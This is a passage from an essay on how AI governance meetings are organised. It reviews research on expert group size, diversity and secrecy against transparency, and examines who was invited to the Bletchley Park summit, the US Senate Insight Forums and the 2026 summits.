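The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem, once its statement is corrected, is trivial because its conclusion is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. In a very large pool, the group of "best individuals" consists of copies of a single best agent, which do no better together than one would alone. A big enough random group includes every kind of agent, and the theorem assumes that one of them can always improve on a solution that isn't the best. Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness,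 not of diversity.

Even a trivial theorem can be useful, but only if its assumptions fit real experts, and this one assumes that a varied group never gets stuck. The simulation's result also depends on how random the values around the circle are. When Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) made them less random, so that a method that worked in one place was more likely to work in another, groups of the best agents could beat random ones. Expertise in AI safety presumably carries over to some extent from one problem to the next, so Hong and Page give no reason to invite people at random.

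The point about copies holds despite Thompson's criticism. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* illustrates it with a simulation in which every member of one group used the same highly accurate method. They all gave the same answer, so 100 of them were no more accurate than one. Groups whose members used a cruder method but differed from one another became more accurate as they grew. An organiser who invites the ten most able AI experts may therefore get less from the tenth than from a somewhat weaker candidate who makes different mistakes.

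### Judging a risk before anyone knows the answer

Navajas and colleagues could check estimates of the Eiffel Tower's height by looking it up, but it may be years before anyone can check a forecast about whether a future AI system will escape its developers' control. This makes it hard to know whom to invite. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) points out that finding the best judge in a group requires reliable evidence of expertise, such as a track record. Even a track record can mislead. Sohn, an economic forecaster who did especially well in the second half of 2005, ranked 34th for his growth forecast and 32nd for his inflation forecast in the first half of 2006. Economists can at least check their forecasts every few months. Organisers of AI meetings have to rely more on reputation, and a researcher may have earned hers by building AI systems, which is a different skill from foreseeing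 the harm they do.

If a question is easy enough that each expert is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 independent experts is almost certainly right. If the question is misleading and each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certainly wrong. Nobody can tell which kind of question it is without knowing the answer, so the majority would look equally convincing in both cases. A joint statement by a hundred AI scientists is therefore much weaker evidence than Condorcet's arithmetic suggests, unless they reached their views from different evidence.

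The research gives more support to several separate groups of roughly five to twelve people, with different training and sources of information, than to one closed meeting of any size. If the groups disagree, policymakers learn that the evidence doesn't settle the question, which a single meeting might have hidden. Even if they agree, they may share an error. The groups could also build a track record by forecasting near-term events, such as whether a new model will pass a particular test within a year. However, someone who is good at predicting next year's test results may be no better than others at predicting a catastrophe.

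Counting votes is also a poor way to report a judgement about danger. If two members of a panel of seven think a system could cause a catastrophe, the majority verdict is that it is safe. A government deciding whether to allow the system would want to know that two members disagreed, and why.

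## Do experts speak more frankly behind closed doors?

The two dissenters on that panel are useful to a government only if they speak up, but people whose careers depend on an outside audience may prefer to keep quiet. A company scientist who doubts her employer's safety tests could alarm investors by saying so in public. An official who accepts a rival government's argument could face accusations of weakness at home. Both have reason to hide their doubts, refuse concessions and posture, that is, take positions to impress people outside the room rather than to inform or persuade those inside it.

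### Negotiating in front of your own side

The political scientist David Stasavage applied this reasoning to bargaining in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004). The people a negotiator represents can't be sure that she shares their interests, and she knows more about the talks than they do, including what the other side will accept. If she makes a small concession in public to secure a good deal, they can't tell whether she judged the situation well or betrayed them. Refusing is the safer way to prove her loyalty, so she may refuse even when the deal would benefit them. The other side's negotiator has the same problem, so the talks may fail even though both sides wanted an agreement.

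If talks are private, a negotiator's side sees only the final agreement. It doesn't know who conceded what, so a concession does less damage to her reputation. But privacy also protects a negotiator who is selling out her side. It therefore helps most when a side has more to fear from deadlock than from betrayal. Two governments that both want to prevent an AI accident might be in that position. Privacy is less suitable when a regulator hopes to work later for the AI company she is negotiating with.

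### An experiment on looking competent

Experts who are forming a joint judgement may have no side to be loyal to, but they still want to look competent. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2016) tested how this affects discussion, using 132 students in Zurich. In each round, two voters had to work out whether a hidden jar was blue (11 blue balls and 9 red) or red (the reverse). Each voter had a one-in-four chance of being well informed, in which case they saw a ball that always matched the jar. The others saw a random ball from the jar, which matched it only 55 per cent of the time. The voters could announce their colours in a straw poll, then chatted online for 90 seconds and voted. The decision was blue unless both voted red, so blue represented the status quo.

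A third student, the observer, then learned the jar's true colour and estimated how likely the voters were to be well informed. The researchers paid voters according to this estimate and gave them nothing for a correct decision. The experiment compared three levels of transparency. Under secrecy, the observer saw only the group's decision. Under "mild transparency", she also saw how each person voted, and under full transparency she saw their messages as well.

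In theory, voters should pool everything they know under secrecy, because the observer can't tell them apart and they share one reputation. The pair can then be wrong only if both are poorly informed, which happens 56 per cent of the time (0.75²). Such pairs are wrong 45 per cent of the time, so the overall error rate is about 25 per cent. Under full transparency, no voter wants to admit to being poorly informed. Announcing blue and then switching to red would reveal this, because a well-informed voter would never need to switch. A poorly informed voter therefore sticks to his own colour even when he thinks his partner is right. Each voter's colour is right 66 per cent of the time, so when the jar is red, both vote for red only 44 per cent of the time and the pair is wrong the other 56 per cent.

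The students came close to these predictions under secrecy and full transparency, but not under mild transparency, where the theory predicted the same error rate as under secrecy.

| What the observer saw | Errors when the jar was blue | Errors when the jar was red | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only (secrecy) | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Decision and votes (mild transparency) | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
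| Decision, votes and messages (full transparency) | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

The chats explain much of the difference. Under secrecy, 92 per cent of voters told their partner whether they were well informed, and almost none lied. Under full transparency, only half said anything about it, and 51 per cent of those who claimed to be well informed were lying. When a partner claimed to be well informed and reported the opposite colour, poorly informed voters always switched under secrecy, but only about 47 per cent did under full transparency, where it was hard to know whom to believe. The students were still more honest than the theory predicted, since 75 per cent of the claims would have been false if the chat had carried no information.

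Under mild transparency, where the discussion was private but the votes were published, 19 per cent of well-informed voters still lied about their colour in the straw poll. The observer judged each person by their own vote, so a well-informed voter lost nothing by misleading their partner and might look better by comparison. Experts at AI meetings that keep the discussion private but publish each participant's position may likewise compete with one another for the outside audience's approval.

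The results don't justify secrecy in every case. The overall difference in errors between secrecy and full transparency was only about six percentage points, which could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that the effect of transparency differed between the two jars. It made groups less likely to abandon the status quo, both when they should have and when they shouldn't have. Suppose a panel can halt the training of an AI model only by unanimous vote. Posturing would then make both justified and unjustified halts rarer. If releasing a model required unanimity instead, the same posturing would help keep dangerous models from the public.

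Real experts usually care about the decision as well as their reputations, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much they would hide. It also assumes that people know how good their own information is. Fehrler and Hughes point out that in a related model, where members don't know their own ability, transparency does at least as well as secrecy. AI researchers judging a danger that nobody has yet seen may be closer to that case. In the published article, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) kept their main conclusion that transparency reduced information sharing in both discussion and voting.

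### The Federal Reserve after 1993

The best evidence on real experts comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. Its staff had recorded meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and most members believed that nothing from the recordings survived. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

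The change lets researchers compare what members said when they thought no outsider would read it with what they said once they expected publication. Formal votes reveal little, because members usually vote with the chairman whatever they said beforehand. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, 2026) calculate that 22 per cent of members' spoken recommendations between 1970 and 2008 differed from the final decision, compared with a dissent rate of 7 per cent in formal votes.

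Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, therefore studied disagreement in the discussion itself, using 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. They found that members became less willing to disagree with Greenspan once they knew about the transcripts. In their 2004 working paper, they reported this change in opinions on both the current interest rate and which way the committee should lean in future. But the economy had changed too, so members may have had less to disagree about, and a simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 can't rule that out.

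Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing new members with experienced ones. Everyone faced the same economy, but newcomers had more reputation to build, so publicity should have affected them more. The researchers used software that groups words into topics to analyse what 19 members said in the four years before and after the change. In each meeting, members first gave prepared assessments of the economy, then responded to Greenspan's interest rate proposal, which required more improvisation. The researchers analysed these two main parts separately.

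In the second part, the average member used 30 per cent more words after 1993 but made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. The discussion had become more like a series of speeches, much as it did in the larger student groups that Fay and colleagues studied, although the committee had not grown. Some of this apparent change may be due to the Federal Reserve's light editing of the transcripts, which also began after 1993 and may have removed short interjections. But the editing would not explain why newcomers changed more than veterans. A newcomer's statements fell by more than those of a colleague with 20 more years of experience, and the difference was 34 per cent of the earlier average. For questions, the difference was 52 per cent. Newcomers also covered a narrower range of topics and became slightly more likely to go along with Greenspan.

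However, newcomers seem to have prepared better for the first part of the meeting. Their use of numbers rose by about half relative to veterans', and they raised a wider range of topics than before. Hansen and colleagues also found that after 1993 newcomers had more influence on the topics that other members, particularly Greenspan, discussed. They conclude that the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity.

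That conclusion is less certain than the changes in speech. Members can recite figures to look competent, and they can influence what others talk about without being right. Iaryczower and colleagues also doubt that extra effort by members matters much, because large staffs prepare material for them. Their study uses 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. It estimates that transparency improved recommendations overall, making them more accurate in recessions but less accurate in booms. Their explanation is that members who expected publication suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low rates to look competent and unbiased.

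On this account, some of the disagreement that disappeared after 1993 was bias that the committee didn't need. But the estimate depends heavily on the model. The correct interest rate for any past meeting is unknown, so the researchers infer whether a recommendation was right from economic forecasts and the pattern of all the members' recommendations. The study does show that a fall in dissent doesn't by itself prove that decisions got worse.

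It also found something close to the posturing that Stasavage described. The heads of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks sit on the committee, and after 1993 their recommendations followed local unemployment more closely. As unemployment in a bank head's region rose from its lowest to its highest level relative to the national rate, the typical recommendation moved from 0.14 percentage points above the committee's chosen interest rate to 0.14 below it. Before 1993 there was no reliable effect. The bank heads may have started to share useful local knowledge, but in the paper's model, larger differences between regions led to more mistakes under transparency and had no effect under secrecy. National delegates at a public AI summit may be similarly tempted to speak to the audience at home.

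Closing a meeting can remove the influence of outsiders, but not that of the people in the room. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes the committee's united front to the unusual power of its chair, who was present both before and after 1993. A junior researcher at a private AI meeting may likewise worry more about a future employer who is attending than about newspaper readers.

Opening a meeting to the public also doesn't guarantee that the public hears the real discussion. Greenspan feared that publicity would push honest exchanges into informal meetings beforehand. He was already visiting other governors in their offices in the week before a meeting to tell them which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues don't think such conversations explain their results, which became stronger when they looked only at the regional bank heads, most of whom worked far from Washington. But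 the hosts of an AI summit can call the main participants in advance, and a livestream would then show little more than a rehearsed discussion.

### Does an audience improve the arguments?

Although an audience can distract speakers, the philosopher and social scientist Jon Elster argued in the 1990s that it can also make them behave better. A speaker who wants more money for her own region can't just demand it in front of the whole country. She has to explain why the spending would be good for everyone, and once she has stated a principle, she looks dishonest if she drops it when it becomes inconvenient. Elster called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", because it can change what people ask for even if their motives stay selfish.

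People can rely on threats when they meet in private. The convention that wrote the US constitution in 1787 met in secret, and a delegate from Delaware warned that if the large states dissolved the union, the small ones would find a foreign ally. Elster compared the convention with the French assembly of 1789 to 1791, which debated in front of a noisy public, and saw drawbacks in both. Secrecy made bargaining cruder but let the American delegates change their minds without embarrassment, while the French public encouraged grandstanding.

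In *Behind Closed Doors* (2004), the political theorist Simone Chambers argues that privacy makes it easier to appeal to narrow interests that outsiders would never accept. Publicity forces speakers to address everyone, but it also tempts them to flatter the audience and keep their arguments shallow. This suggests that an AI company might argue in a closed meeting that a safety rule would cost it too much, but argue in public that the rule would hold back medical research. Outsiders can challenge the public argument more easily, but the private one may be closer to the company's real reason.

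Jürg Steiner and colleagues looked for both effects in national parliaments in *Deliberative Politics in Action* (2004). They scored speeches on criteria including how fully speakers justified their demands, whether they appealed to the common good and how they treated opposing arguments. Politicians were more respectful in private committees, but in public debates they justified their positions more fully and appealed to the common good more often. The comparison can't isolate the effect of privacy. Committees are also smaller than full chambers and often work on a bill before the parties have fixed their positions, which may have made members more respectful.

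In *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007), Daniel Naurin tested the civilising argument by comparing how industry lobbyists in Brussels and Stockholm argued in public and in private. If Elster's mechanism were at work, their private letters to officials should have been more openly selfish. Naurin found no such effect, and if anything the lobbyists were more self-interested in public. Even in private, a lobbyist who wants an official's help has to offer reasons the official can use. In public, she also has to show her own members that she is fighting for them.

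The lobbyists Naurin studied had to persuade people who didn't share their interests, which may have disciplined them more than publicity would. The result is therefore less reassuring about a closed meeting in which AI companies mostly talk to one another. The companies can appeal to a shared interest in light regulation without anyone asking what the rest of society gains. Inviting a sceptical regulator or a union representative might improve the arguments even if the discussion stays private.

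### Reasons particular to AI

Besides avoiding posturing, AI experts have security reasons to meet privately. A researcher may know how to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and colleagues may need the details to prevent it. Publishing the discussion would give those details to attackers. Even someone who thinks publicity improves debate should then want the technical part of the meeting closed.

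Some information should perhaps be kept even from participants in a closed meeting. Guest and colleagues describe three ways "capabilities diffusion", their term for the leaking of methods for building more powerful AI, could do harm. Institutions might refuse to let their staff attend, faster progress might leave less time to prepare for dangerous systems, and more organisations might become able to build them, which would make coordination harder and reckless use more likely. Guest and colleagues suggest forbidding technical specifics, choosing participants who will respect that rule, and concentrating on concepts. They also suggest that organisers might leave out researchers who work directly on the most powerful systems, though those researchers have some of the knowledge that a closed meeting is supposed to draw out.

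Guest and colleagues don't think the risk of experts revealing discoveries justifies abandoning such talks. A researcher who wants to share a discovery can already publish it or present it at a conference, and American and Chinese experts are likely to be especially careful with each other. A less obvious risk is that people who hear how dangerous AI could become will mainly conclude that it is powerful and that their own side should get it first. Guest and colleagues say they have seen people react this way, but offer only anecdotes. They advise against dwelling on military uses because doing so encourages participants to think about winning. Meeting in private doesn't prevent this reaction, and the absence of critics may make it harder to notice.

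Closed meetings also protect trade secrets poorly. The Chatham House Rule lets participants use what they hear, so a company that reveals an unpublished training method gives it to every competitor present. Telling only a regulator, under a legal duty of confidence, would be safer. A company can more easily share a failed safety test if the description doesn't reveal how it built the model, but it may still worry that rivals will use the failure to win customers.

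Employees may fear their own company more than its competitors. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which said that confidentiality agreements prevented staff from voicing concerns. The Chatham House Rule would keep an employee's name out of the newspapers, but it wouldn't release her from a confidentiality agreement or hide what she said from a manager in the same meeting. Organisers who want to hear from worried employees may have to invite them separately from their employers.

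Participants in talks between American and Chinese experts also face political risks. Guest and colleagues warn that people at home may see them as consorting with an adversary, or that officials may accuse them of conducting foreign policy without permission. Some scientists who attended the Pugwash Conferences during the Cold War lost influence in this way, and President Johnson's administration kept its distance from the meetings because it feared attacks over contact with communists. Hiding who said what can also keep people from rejecting a good proposal because of who suggested it. Other precautions, such as including people from third countries and making clear that everyone speaks only for themselves, don't require secrecy.

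Closed meetings can hide participants' identities from the press, but Guest and colleagues think it neither possible nor desirable to hide them from governments. An expert who expects an official to question her when she gets home still has reason to be careful about what she says, even if no journalist learns she attended. This may limit frankness most in the talks where supporters of closed meetings consider it most valuable.

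The case for confidentiality in AI talks still rests mainly on analogy. Guest and colleagues based their advice on three earlier conferences or series of meetings, their own judgement, and handbooks on track II diplomacy, which deal mostly with violent conflict. They did not compare AI meetings that used the Chatham House Rule with similar ones that didn't. They also warn that confidentiality may do more harm than good in meetings between governments. If a meeting particularly needs public legitimacy, they suggest considering letting journalists attend, as the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering did.

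Closed meetings reduce accountability most when somebody says one thing in private and another in public. Suppose an executive admits at a closed meeting that his company's tests could miss a dangerous ability, then assures legislators a week later that the model is safe. The admission may help the experts in the room improve the tests. But the Chatham House Rule stops them from exposing him, so the legislators have to decide whether to believe him without knowing what he said at the meeting.

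## Who is left out of closed meetings on AI, and what is lost?

The legislators in that example can at least summon the executive and question him. A nurse whose hospital uses AI to plan staffing has no such power, and publishing everything he said in private would not give her, or anyone else without a seat in the meeting, a way to answer him.

### The guests at Bletchley Park

Shortly before the summit, the UK government published a list of the 120 organisations, not counting itself, that would attend. They were 46 universities, research bodies and civil society groups, 40 industry bodies, 27 foreign governments and seven international organisations. None is a trade union. Some labels are debatable. The government grouped Cohere for AI, the research arm of an AI company, with academia and civil society, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, with industry. The list doesn't show how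 many people each organisation sent. Scientific American, in *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, put the final attendance at about 150.

Clifford had announced that only the companies building the most powerful models would be invited, but the industry guests don't fit that rule. In *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), the news site UKTN counted 34 technology companies among the 40 industry bodies. The list included Sony, the cybersecurity firm Darktrace and the defence start-up Helsing. The organisers may have had good reasons to invite them. But once they had admitted companies that had something useful to say about powerful models without building them, it became harder to explain why no union qualified.

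The UK government kept the guest list short mainly because it wanted to discuss two dangers of the most advanced AI: that people would misuse it, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and that humans would lose control of it. The government accepted that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate and put people out of work, but it thought that national governments and bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe were already dealing with those problems. Another reason, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), was that the historic venue had limited space.

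The UK government also said it had heard from hundreds of people and organisations at 24 events before the summit, and that a minister attended most of them. Participants raised discrimination, job losses and disinformation. However, the government had published the summit's objectives before it asked for these views, so people could comment on the agenda but had little chance to set it.

### Two protests with different demands

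Cantwell-Corn, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, lists the main signatories of the letter to the prime minister, including human rights groups such as Amnesty International and Privacy International, consumer groups, academics, and British, American, European and international union federations that together represent tens of millions of workers. In the letter, which the TUC reprinted in full, they wrote about workers fired by algorithm and borrowers unfairly profiled because of their postcode. They wanted the communities most exposed to such harms to have an "equal seat at the table".

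On the first day of the summit, some of the guests published a statement of their own. Scientific American attributed it to 11 organisations, but the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) lists seven organisations and five individuals. The signatories included the Algorithmic Justice League, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser. The AI Now Institute signed both this statement and the outside letter.

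The guests asked governments to enforce existing laws and to pass new ones that would require independent testing, give regulators power to punish companies and let people who had been harmed seek redress. They wanted researchers to study AI where people use it, not only in laboratories. They also wanted research that informs policy to be independent of industry, because companies should not "assign and mark their own homework".

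The outsiders mainly wanted to be invited, while the guests mainly wanted laws, which suggests that the guests didn't think attending was enough. The guests also called themselves "a limited few" and urged governments to invite more people from outside the Global North. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) describes the signatories as based in the UK and the US, so their own group had the same gap.

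### The Senate's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were inadequate for AI and convened nine private "Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. The first had 22 guests, including Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. VentureBeat reported that the organisers would not admit the press or the public but promised a readout. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) records that more than 65 senators came and that the organisers did not allow questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, said that closed sessions for technology giants set a "terrible precedent".

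Schumer's guests were diverse, but about 60 per cent of them were public figures from well-known technology companies, so the group was not balanced. He described them as "balanced and diverse", according to Axios (2023), and pointed to those from labour, civil rights, academia and defence. Fortune (2023) confirms that civil rights and labour leaders attended.

Later guest lists were more mixed. Over the first six forums, 44 of the 108 guests came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks) and 14 from academia. Five of the 15 guests at the forum on work came from unions, but unions supplied only 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven forums. The forum on national security was less mixed, with most of its 21 guests coming from technology and defence. Miller counted only two civil liberties groups and one union among them. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist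 who attended the fourth forum, welcomed the wider range of later guests but said the unbalanced first forum was probably the one most people had noticed.

### The same complaint in 2026

Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, criticised that year's G7 summit, where heads of state met with the chief executives of technology companies. She preferred the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 researchers from many disciplines and regions and publishes its findings. That panel is far smaller than the Bletchley Park summit. She objected to who took part in the G7 summit and how little outsiders could check, and simply making the meeting larger would not have resolved her objections.

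At a White House lunch on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on self-regulation. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), Mackenzie Austin objected that executives and officials were making such decisions in private, with no vote and no political accountability.

The most lopsided published count comes from Dublin, where the Irish government planned an invitation-only summit for 14 October. Five days beforehand, Carolan (2026) reported in *At Ireland's AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* that companies and business groups had 37 of the 45 speaking slots. European commissioners and Irish ministers had seven. The last went to a trade unionist, whom the organisers added after unions complained in July and who was to share ten minutes with an employers' group. A panel on AI in health care had speakers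 from four companies and none from patients' groups or health authorities. The summit was very large, though its choice of speakers was narrow. The organisers expected about 1,500 people and had not published the names of those attending.

| Event | Places for industry | Other places |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 40 of 120 organisations (33%) | 46 academic or civil society bodies, 27 governments, 7 international organisations |
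| First six Senate forums, 2023 | 44 of 108 guests (41%) | Nearly 40 from civil society, 14 academics, others |
| Dublin, 2026 | 37 of 45 speaking slots (82%) | 7 commissioners and ministers, 1 trade unionist |

These percentages don't show a trend, because they count different things: organisations, guests and speaking slots. The Dublin audience may have been more varied than its speakers.

A meeting can also admit more people without giving them more influence. The organisers of the New Delhi summit in February 2026 admitted the general public and put civil society sessions on the main programme. Yet *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that civil society could not attend on the day the Indian prime minister spoke to heads of state and executives. The paper describes a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly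 invite such groups to speak but still exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions. Hickok and colleagues ran an event alongside the summit and themselves wanted more influence in the process they are judging.

### Should everyone affected have a say?

Critics of these meetings make three separate objections, and a guest list that answers one may not answer the others. The moral objection is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, even if their participation wouldn't improve the decision. Philosophers call this the all-affected principle. It is meant to solve an old puzzle about democracy, that people can't vote on who may vote unless somebody has already chosen the voters.

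The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the most natural version of the principle, which gives a vote to everyone the decision actually affects, is circular. Suppose the people at a meeting have to choose between restricting exports of AI chips and restricting the use of AI in hiring. The first choice would affect engineers abroad, and the second would affect job applicants at home. Nobody can tell which group should attend until the participants have chosen, and their choice may depend on who attends.

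Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible choice might affect. He recognised that this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, which points towards world government. As more practical alternatives, he considered limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate those it harms.

Under Goodin's version of the principle, billions of people have a claim to take part in decisions about catastrophic AI risk, and ministers and executives can't treat those decisions as theirs alone. But an organiser can't use the principle to choose which hundred people to invite. Goodin's alternatives are more useful here. A law that let people claim damages from AI companies would protect many who could never attend a summit. The civil society guests at Bletchley Park asked for this kind of redress, among other things.

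The moral objection is more pressing when decision-makers ignore what most people want. Austin cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction while the government put safeguards in place. The companies and the president agreed to neither at the September lunch. People might answer differently after hearing the downsides of a pause, but nobody at the lunch was responsible for finding out whether they would.

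### What do the absent groups know?

A second objection is that experts make worse judgements when they don't hear from people who have seen the harm. In Stasser and Titus's experiments, groups often overlooked facts that only one member knew. A group is even less likely to consider a fact that none of its members knows. Carrier told Tech Monitor that the plan for the Bletchley Park summit assumed governments and companies knew enough to recognise the harms by themselves. Britain's national academies made a related point after the summit, describing AI as more than a technical matter in a joint statement published by the Royal Academy of Engineering.

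This objection is weaker than it looks for many of the harms in the protesters' letter, because the government already knew about them. It had named discrimination and job losses in its introduction to the summit and heard about them again at the side events, but it chose to discuss something else. The protesters were disputing its priorities more than its knowledge. Chinasa Okolo, a researcher who attended, gave Scientific American a better example. She said the main conversations left out the harm AI does to data labellers, the workers who prepare the material from which AI systems learn. Neither the government's introduction nor its summary of the side events mentions these workers.

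The Senate forums show what labour leaders and civil rights lawyers can add to a discussion of AI. Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, spoke about using its software to find child predators and identify Russian soldiers. A labour leader replied that others had used facial recognition to watch workers and unmask protesters. Bonnie Castillo, a registered nurse who led the union National Nurses United, attended the forum on work and wrote on X that hospitals had for years used error-prone software to try to replace nurses' judgement. Damon Hewitt, a civil rights lawyer, described 85,000 automated calls made in 2020, mostly to Black Americans, to discourage them from voting by post. He warned that AI would let such callers target people more precisely and imitate trusted voices.

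These examples all concern harms that people have already suffered. Extreme risks also involve people other than AI researchers, though it is less obvious what a nurse or a union could add to a discussion of AI escaping human control. The Center for AI Policy's *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* criticises the make-up of a US government board set up to advise on protecting essential infrastructure. By the paper's count, ten of the members came from AI companies and none from a utility. An engineer at a power company knows what would happen if an attacker shut down her control room, even if she knows little about training AI models.

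Inviting such people helps only if they have time to speak. The fourth Senate forum gave 16 guests two hours, an average of seven and a half minutes each. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity in technology, wanted to say more about discrimination in lending but ran out of time. Several people told Miller that Ton-That got a notable share of the speaking time.

Critics also argue that the guest list sets the agenda. At Bletchley Park, the government chose the subject first and then looked for suitable guests, so the agenda largely determined the guest list. The guests had more influence at the Senate's national security forum. Schumer opened it by stressing competition with China and put the first questions to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt and most of the technology guests called for more government money for military AI, and there was little discussion of the dangers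 of spending it. A union president, Matthew Biggs, was the one who said that senators should not throw billions of dollars at technology of uncertain value.

### Do companies help write their own rules?

The objection about power is that a company in the meeting can steer the rules that will later bind it. In the extreme case, which political scientists call regulatory capture, a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. Clifford answered that an invitation exposed powerful companies to scrutiny, but that depends on what happens after they accept. At the first Senate forum, the executives sat in front of two-thirds of the Senate, but the senators could not question them.

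Some of the evidence for capture is thin. Scientific American noted that the summit's programme used the term "frontier AI", which echoes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But shared vocabulary doesn't show who influenced whom, and the British government said it had drawn on definitions from both civil society and companies. The magazine also mentioned an executive order that some academics thought favoured large companies over open-source developers, but President Biden issued it two days before the summit, so it can't have resulted from anything said there.

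At the Senate's forum on catastrophic risk, Schumer asked each of the 17 guests how likely AI was to lead to doom. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that several people said zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. He was surprised that the senators had invited them. Russell had campaigned for a pause in AI development, so his account is not neutral, and nobody has published a full list of the answers. An executive may also have joined the industry because she already thought the risk was negligible. Even so, a senator who averaged the answers would have unintentionally given the industry's financial interests a large weight.

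Hosts can have financial interests too. When Ireland was planning the Dublin summit, it was also chairing the final negotiations on changes to Europe's digital rules, including its main privacy law. Carolan reports that Microsoft and Apple paid about 40 per cent of Ireland's corporate tax in the previous year. Giving technology companies most of the speaking slots looks worse in these circumstances than it would at a trade fair.

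None of these cases links a particular rule to something a company said in a closed meeting. Seat counts measure access, which doesn't always lead to influence, and outsiders who can't see the discussion can't tell how often it does. Companies can also shape the rules without attending any meeting. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, argues that a few firms are in effect writing a new constitution, because citizens increasingly read, remember and decide through AI systems that those firms design. If she is right, changing summit guest lists would leave most of the companies' power in place.

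### How defenders of short guest lists can reply

The civil society groups weren't elected either. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said that the letter's signatories represented the interests of millions of people, but most of those people had no part in choosing them. Governments can claim a broader mandate. The British government told Parliament that the 28 governments behind the summit's declaration represented most of the world's population, but they included those of China and Saudi Arabia, whose people can't vote them out. Unions have a stronger claim to represent people than most campaign groups do, because they answer to their members. Cantwell-Corn put the membership of the TUC's 48 unions at 5.5 million.

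This reply defeats the claim that a particular charity deserves a seat as the public's representative, but not the public's own claim, which organisers could try to meet in other ways, such as citizens' panels. It also doesn't answer the objection about knowledge, since a nurse knows what the software in her hospital does whether or not anybody voted for her. And it doesn't justify the influence of companies, which nobody elected either.

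Defenders can also say that no guest list could represent everyone exposed to a global catastrophe. If a hundred guests represented humanity equally, each would speak for about 80 million people. Adding guests also draws attention to narrower groups that are still missing. Schumer invited the Writers Guild of America to his first forum, but more than 70 artists who use generative AI still wrote to him because they wanted a voice of their own. Verdict reported that small and medium-sized businesses asked for more representation at Bletchley Park. A group's absence therefore doesn't by itself prove that a guest list is unfair.

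Even if a meeting can't include everyone, people can still object to how it divides its places. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. If a catastrophe could kill everyone, an AI executive and a farmer in Kenya both have their lives at stake. The executive may also have a fortune at stake, but few people would accept that as a reason to let her gamble with the farmer's life. Giving companies a third of the places therefore needs some other justification, such as what they know or what only they can change. People can also still object that the meeting leaves out useful knowledge, because fixing that would take only a few more well-chosen guests.

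Another reply is that a purely advisory meeting takes no decision away from anybody. Any bill that followed the Senate forums would still have needed a vote in Congress. The Center for AI Policy thought the membership of the infrastructure board mattered less than the lack of a law letting officials stop the release of an unsafe model.

Where a meeting really is advisory, this largely answers the moral objection, but it fits the second day at Bletchley Park less well. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's statement on that day's session, lists the leaders of ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies as jointly recognising the importance of governments and developers working together. It lists no civil society group. The commitment was mild, but the participants were making it themselves, not advising someone else. The executives at the White House lunch also signed an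 agreement. The objections about knowledge and power apply even to pure advice, because advisers influence which options a decision-maker considers. For example, senators who hear only that military AI needs more money are likely to debate how much to spend, not whether to spend more.

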